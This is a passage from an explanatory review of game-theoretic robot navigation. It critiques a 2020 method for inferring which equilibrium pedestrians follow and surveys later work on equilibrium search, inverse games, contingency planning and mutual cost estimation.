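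### Humans who play the robot's game

The simulated humans followed an equilibrium of the same game that the robot was solving. The robot knew their cost functions and goals and observed their states exactly. These conditions are reasonable for a first test, because there would have been little point in trying the algorithm on people if it had failed here. It succeeded, which is good evidence that when the model is right, the robot can use the particles to identify an equilibrium from movement and make the encounter easier for everyone.

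The simulations provide no evidence that the model is right about people. The simulated humans kept to their equilibrium exactly, apart from small numerical errors, so the results can't show whether a Gaussian with a noise setting of 0.1 would fit real pedestrians. All the humans in a run also followed the same equilibrium, so the simulations didn't test the assumption that people agree among themselves.

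The robot may have had another advantage that it would not have with real pedestrians. Peters and colleagues don't explain in detail how they selected the humans' equilibria. If they drew them with the same random seeds as the robot's particles, which would have been the obvious method, then the equilibria that the humans followed most often were also the ones that the robot was most likely to have among its candidates.

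### A baseline that is easy to beat

A robot that picks an equilibrium at random and never reconsiders is a weak baseline. The comparison isolates the value of inference fairly well, because both robots use the same game and solver. But probably nobody would use the random robot in a building, so outperforming it doesn't show that the method is better than what a designer would otherwise use.

Peters and colleagues did not test two simple alternatives. One is a fixed convention, such as always choosing the counterclockwise motion. The other is to choose the equilibrium with the lowest cost, which with three players would narrow the choice to the two circular motions. Both rules would probably have done badly in their simulations, where the humans picked an equilibrium at random, but they might do much better among people who share a custom or tend to find efficient solutions. A fair comparison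 would need data on which equilibria real people choose.

The simulations also left out planners that predict first and then plan. Peters notes in the dissertation that such planners often assume other agents will keep a constant velocity. This prediction takes very little compute, and a planner that corrects it ten times a second might avoid many of the same conflicts. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much the robot gains from modelling the encounter as a game at all.

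At the other extreme, they could have included a robot that was told the humans' equilibrium from the start. The difference between its costs and the aligned robot's would have shown how much the aligned robot loses while it is still working out that equilibrium. If the difference were small, a better inference method could improve little.

### Encounters left for later

All the humans in the experiments were simulated. Peters and colleagues ran the full planner only with two or four of them, so they did not test a robot meeting one person, which is probably the most common encounter. They also did not program any simulated human to switch to another equilibrium halfway through, which would be a demanding test because the algorithm keeps all its old evidence.

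The simulations never included two robots trying to infer each other's choice. If two robots using the alignment method met in a corridor, each would be looking for a choice the other had not yet made, and might mistake the other's first guess for a choice. They could settle on a side by luck, or keep switching at the same time.

Peters and colleagues propose a future study with human participants to test whether their model applies in the real world. Besides trying generalized QMDP, they suggest handling people who change their minds by giving the model a probability of switching between equilibria, which could be higher when staying with the current one would serve the person's objectives poorly. They also propose using the same inference to estimate information about people that the simulated robot was given, including the parameters of their objectives.

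## What later experiments and methods added

The 2020 method can infer an equilibrium only if one of its random seeds leads to it. Bhatt, Askari and colleagues (2024), in *MultiNash-PF*, replaced the random seeds with a more systematic search and tested the new method with a robot and a real person. Like the 2020 method, it takes everyone's objectives as given and infers only the equilibrium.

### Finding equilibria without random seeds

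MultiNash-PF works on potential games. In such a game, one function, called the potential, captures every player's incentives: if a player changes its plan while the others keep theirs, its own cost and the potential change by the same amount. Bhatt and colleagues obtain a potential game by making each player's cost depend only on its own path and control effort. The players affect each other only through shared constraints $g$, such as a minimum distance. The potential is then the sum of everyone's costs, and the method looks for trajectories that obey the equations of motion and locally solve

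$$\min_{x,\,u}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(x_i, u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x, u) \le 0.$$

Every local minimum of this problem is a local Nash equilibrium. At such a minimum, no player can lower its own cost by a small change that respects the constraints, because the change wouldn't affect the other players' costs and so would also lower the sum of the players' costs. An ordinary optimiser can therefore find an equilibrium without solving a separate problem for each player. Some equilibria may not be minima of the sum, so the method can miss them. The costs are also less realistic than those in the 2020 paper in one respect, because they give a player no reason to keep more than the minimum distance.

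MultiNash-PF uses a particle filter to find several minima. Each particle is a rough set of trajectories for all players, rather than a solved game as in the 2020 method. The filter builds the trajectories step by step and favours motion that stays near each player's straight-line path, takes little effort and respects the constraints. Particles therefore gather around different low-cost solutions. The method groups similar particles, averages each group and passes the averages to IPOPT, a standard optimiser, which turns each one into an equilibrium.

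In the harder of two simulations, two agents had to swap places around an obstacle with a radius of 4 m. They could pass it on opposite sides, which gives two equilibria, or take the same side with one giving way to the other, which gives four more. Over 100 runs, Bhatt and colleagues compared MultiNash-PF with random starts:

| | Random starts | MultiNash-PF |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser runs needed to find all six equilibria | 18.64 ± 7.57 | 6 |
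| Total time | 6.71 ± 2.83 s | 3.36 ± 0.59 s |

If random starts reached all six equilibria equally often, finding them all would take about 15 runs on average. The higher figure suggests that some equilibria were harder to reach or that some runs failed. MultiNash-PF used a third as many runs but only halved the time, because each run took longer (about 0.50 s against 0.36 s). The random baseline stopped once it had found all six equilibria. A robot wouldn't have that number in advance, so MultiNash-PF's advantage might be larger in practice.

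Bhatt and colleagues write that the random seeding used in 2020 performs poorly compared with their method, but their baseline gave random starts to IPOPT rather than the 2020 solver. That solver needed only 50 ms to solve a three-player game from scratch, so 19 random starts might have taken it about a second. The games and computers differ too much to say which method is faster, but the experiment is better evidence about wasted starts than about computing time.

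### A robot and a person swap places

In the hardware trial, a person and a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, swapped places while a motion-capture system tracked them. The robot computed two equilibria beforehand, one in which both kept to their right and one in which both kept to their left. As the person walked, the robot measured the distance between their actual path and their path in each equilibrium. Once the two distances differed by more than a set threshold, it followed the closer equilibrium. In the run that Bhatt and colleagues illustrate, the robot had not chosen an equilibrium after two seconds but had done so by four. This rule is more cautious than the 2020 one, which makes the robot act on the most likely equilibrium from the first step.

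The robot identified the person's side, avoided a collision and reached its goal in all ten trials. This is encouraging, but a robot with a 20% failure rate would still succeed in all ten about 11% of the time. The experiment tested no other method, so a much simpler one might have done equally well.

The experimenters also told the person which side to take, choosing it at random each time, so the person had a side in mind from the start and nothing to negotiate with the robot. Unlike the 2020 simulations, the trial provides evidence that a robot can recognise a choice of equilibrium from real human movement. But it doesn't test whether people settle on an equilibrium when nobody tells them which side to take.

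### Working out what people want

All of this assumes that the robot knows where people are going. Peters had already tried to relax that assumption in a 2020 master's thesis, using a particle filter to keep a belief over unknown parameters of the game. According to *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this is a significant computing burden because the robot has to solve many games during the encounter. For example, if a robot tried ten values for each of the two coordinates of one person's goal, it would have 100 games to solve. For two people it would have 10,000, and each game could have several equilibria.

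Later work mostly treats the task as an inverse game. An ordinary game solver starts from the players' objectives and computes how they will move. An inverse game starts from how they moved and looks for the objectives that would explain it. In the 2026 dissertation, Peters sets this up as maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed motion $y$ most probable,

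$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ p(y \mid \theta),$$

on the condition that the motion is an equilibrium of the game with those parameters. The optimiser estimates the players' objectives, their current states and their future decisions all at once. A second method in the dissertation handles constraints such as collision avoidance, and adjusts its estimate in small steps as new observations come in, so the robot can change its plan during the encounter. Peters tested the dissertation's methods mainly in simulation, and demonstrated some of them on a mobile ground robot.

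These methods infer objectives, not equilibria, so even a perfect estimate of the objectives would leave the corridor problem unsolved. A robot can also confuse uncertainty about objectives with uncertainty about equilibria. Suppose a pedestrian slows down before a crossing. They may be unusually cautious, or they may have ordinary preferences and be following an equilibrium in which they go second. A robot that considers only one equilibrium for each set of objectives could mistake an ordinary pedestrian for a cautious one, and then misjudge them at the next crossing. A full solution would have to infer both objectives and equilibria at once, which multiplies the number of possibilities again.

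### Planning for more than one possibility

*Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (Lidard, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes work by So and colleagues, who group the equilibria into clusters, use a Bayesian update to infer which one people are following, and then hedge between them with a QMDP-style estimate of the costs, much as the 2020 paper had proposed.

Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, went further by letting the robot take into account that its doubt will probably end soon. Their method keeps a belief about people's objectives, which they call intents, and does not infer equilibria. In their main example, a car approaches a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may be heading for either side. The car makes one plan for each possibility, but the plans must begin with the same actions. They may branch only at a time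 $t_b$, when the car expects to know what the pedestrian wants. The car minimises

$$\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, J_R\big(z^R_\theta, z^H_\theta\big),$$

where $b(\theta)$ is the probability of intent $\theta$, $J_R$ is the car's cost, and $z^R_\theta$ and $z^H_\theta$ are the paths of the car and the pedestrian if that intent is the true one.

The branching time $t_b$ determines how cautiously the car drives. If $t_b$ is the first step, the plans have no part in common, and the car has to pick one, usually the likeliest. With two equally likely intents, it has a 50% chance of being on a collision course. If $t_b$ is the end of the horizon, the car plans as if it will never learn the true intent, so it treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard. With a branching time between these extremes, it can roll forward slowly in a way that suits both outcomes.

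The car estimates $t_b$ by simulating the pedestrian acting perfectly on each intent in turn and checking how soon the car's belief would become nearly certain (about 96% with two intents). As with QMDP, this method gives the car no incentive to seek information.

Peters and colleagues tested this in simulations of the road crossing and of a highway overtaking manoeuvre, with 70 starting positions and five levels of noise in how closely people followed the predictions. The planner that acted on the most likely intent failed significantly more often than the contingency planner, whose failure rate stayed below 1%. So did a planner that assumed others would keep a constant velocity, a simple baseline that the 2020 experiments lacked. The planner that assumed the intent would never become clear was about as safe as the contingency planner but had higher costs. The contingency planner's lower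 cost depended on a good estimate of $t_b$. A version that always assumed the intent would become clear one step later lost much of the advantage.

The 2020 robot also acts on the most likely possibility, so these results suggest that it would benefit from hedging. The evidence is indirect because the possibilities in the test were intents rather than equilibria. The method would probably extend to equilibria, because each hypothesis can have its own costs and constraints, and a constraint could fix who passes on which side. But someone has to supply the list of hypotheses, and the computation grows with the number of combinations of the players' possible intents.

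### How much hedging helps

Jain and colleagues more directly compared the ways of inferring and using objectives. They trained a neural network to produce a range of plausible objectives from observed motion, using simulated encounters and a game solver built into the training process. Training took about 14 hours, but the trained network could draw 1,000 samples in about 7 ms because sampling didn't require solving any games. Like contingency games, the method infers only objectives.

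They simulated 1,500 encounters at an intersection, where an oncoming car either went straight or turned left across the robot's path. The table gives the collision rates when the other car turned left.

| How the robot chose its plan | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Likeliest objective from the network | 0.78% | 2.24% |
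| Plan for two groups of the network's samples | 0.0% | 0.86% |

(A "collision" here means coming closer than the cars ever did when the robot knew the other car's goal, so it need not involve contact.)

Maximum likelihood did badly because a car about to turn left looks just like one about to go straight. Both goals explain its motion equally well, so the estimator returned one more or less arbitrarily. The network had learned from its training data that left turns were common.

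Most of the improvement came from better inference rather than from hedging. Judging by the rates, the first column covers about 129 encounters, which would make the difference between the last two rows a single collision. Hedging made more difference when the robot arrived first. In those encounters, the robot that acted on the most likely objective sometimes entered the intersection at the same moment as the other car, and both had to brake. When the other car went straight, hedging made the robot slightly too cautious. So if the 2020 robot infers the equilibrium well, acting on the most likely one may be a smaller weakness than it seems.

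The network's training data came from the same mix of straight and turning cars as the test, an advantage it wouldn't have on a real road. The 2020 simulations may have favoured the robot in a similar way.

Jain and colleagues also gave the network a camera image of the other car. In a more realistic driving simulator, this lowered the collision rate from 1.57% to 0.0% when a left-turning car arrived first. The 2020 paper had assumed that people coordinate through cues that robots can hardly detect, but here a robot does use a visual cue. The cue was an easy one, though, because every blue car turned left and every red car went straight.

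### Choosing an equilibrium instead of inferring it

Some recent planners select an equilibrium by a rule instead of inferring one. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025), Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues let the designer state a goal for the whole group, such as a weighted sum of everyone's costs. Their algorithm searches a graph of possible joint movements. For each candidate, an inner search checks whether any robot could do better by changing only its own path. If one could, the algorithm discards that candidate and everything that would follow from it. It returns the remaining equilibrium that best meets the group goal. At a four-way intersection, for instance, the car with the larger weight went first.

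If every robot used the same group goal, they would normally all pick the same equilibrium without having to observe each other. People have not agreed on such a goal, so this is more useful for a fleet of robots than for a robot in a crowd. The method can also be slow. Problems with two robots usually took a few seconds at most, but one racetrack problem with three robots took almost nine minutes.

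Engle and colleagues also simulated agents that follow different equilibria of the same game, and in most cases the agents collided. They collided in almost all scenarios even when each one observed the others and recomputed its own preferred equilibrium at every step. Engle and colleagues give no counts, and agents that each insist on their preferred equilibrium are a hard case. Still, this supports the 2020 paper's premise that a robot needs to settle on the same equilibrium as the others, and that replanning often is not enough.

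KLGame, a method by Lidard and colleagues, adds a penalty to each player's cost for departing from a reference policy, which can be a model trained on human behaviour. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. At zero, the players minimise only their original costs, and at very large values they imitate the reference policy. KLGame does not infer the players' objectives. It could help with a problem that the 2020 method leaves to the designer, because a model trained on real movement would reflect local customs, unlike random seeds.

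In *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*, Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026) explicitly list the ways of passing. Two paths belong to the same homotopy class if one can bend smoothly into the other without crossing an obstacle, so passing somebody on the left and on the right are different classes. Their planner generates a path for each class, ranks the combinations by length, smoothness and crowding, and solves a potential game for the best few. It then picks the solution with the lowest cost, which includes a penalty for switching from its previous choice. The planner does not infer equilibria or objectives.

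In 100 simulated scenarios with three agents, this planner finished 9% sooner than a potential-game planner that started from straight lines, and the average minimum distance between agents rose from 2.06 m to 2.53 m. With the faster solver setting, each step took about 22 ms for three agents and 168 ms for five. The 2020 method averaged 3.2 s for five players, although it ran on a different computer and solved a different game. With six agents, the new planner took more than a second per step.

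Imran and colleagues then ran the planner on two wheeled robots while a pedestrian walked among them unpredictably, without keeping to any equilibrium. The 2020 method assumes that everyone does keep to one. The robots found a way around the pedestrian, whereas the solver of the simpler potential game crashed, so being able to switch to a different way of passing evidently helped. But they don't report how many trials they ran, and one central computer planned for both robots, so coordinating the two was not a problem.

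### When both sides are learning

The 2020 simulations also left out encounters in which each side is trying to work out the other. In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, Soltanian and Zhang (2026) studied such encounters when the agents don't know each other's objectives. In their main test, two cars cross an intersection without knowing how aggressive the other driver is. A common shortcut is to have each car assume that the other already knows its aggressiveness. This biases its estimate, because the other car is acting on a guess. With their algorithm, N-PACE, each car estimates both how aggressive the other car is and how aggressive the other car currently believes it to be.

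In 300 simulated crossings, the shortcut led to 13 collisions and N-PACE to 4. Soltanian and Zhang then gave each car a reason to make itself understood, by adding

$$\eta\,\lVert \hat{\theta} - \theta \rVert^2$$

to its cost, where $\theta$ is its true aggressiveness and $\hat{\theta}$ is what the other car will believe after the next step. With $\eta = 0.1$ there was one collision, and with $\eta = 1$ or $10$ there were none. The cars accelerated and braked harder but crossed sooner, in about 1.5 s on average instead of 1.6 s. This fits the hallway study in which people preferred robots that signalled a side early, although those robots signalled a side and these cars signal a preference.

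N-PACE requires each car to know how the other learns and what it believed at the start. Engineers can arrange that between robots, but with people they would have to guess. In a lane-merging simulation, the algorithm still converged when the cars' assumptions about each other's starting beliefs were off by up to 70%, but began to fail with larger errors.

Cars that knew each other's aggressiveness from the start had no collisions. They also ran the same solver, which probably led them to the same equilibrium every time, so knowing the objectives may not have been enough by itself to prevent collisions.
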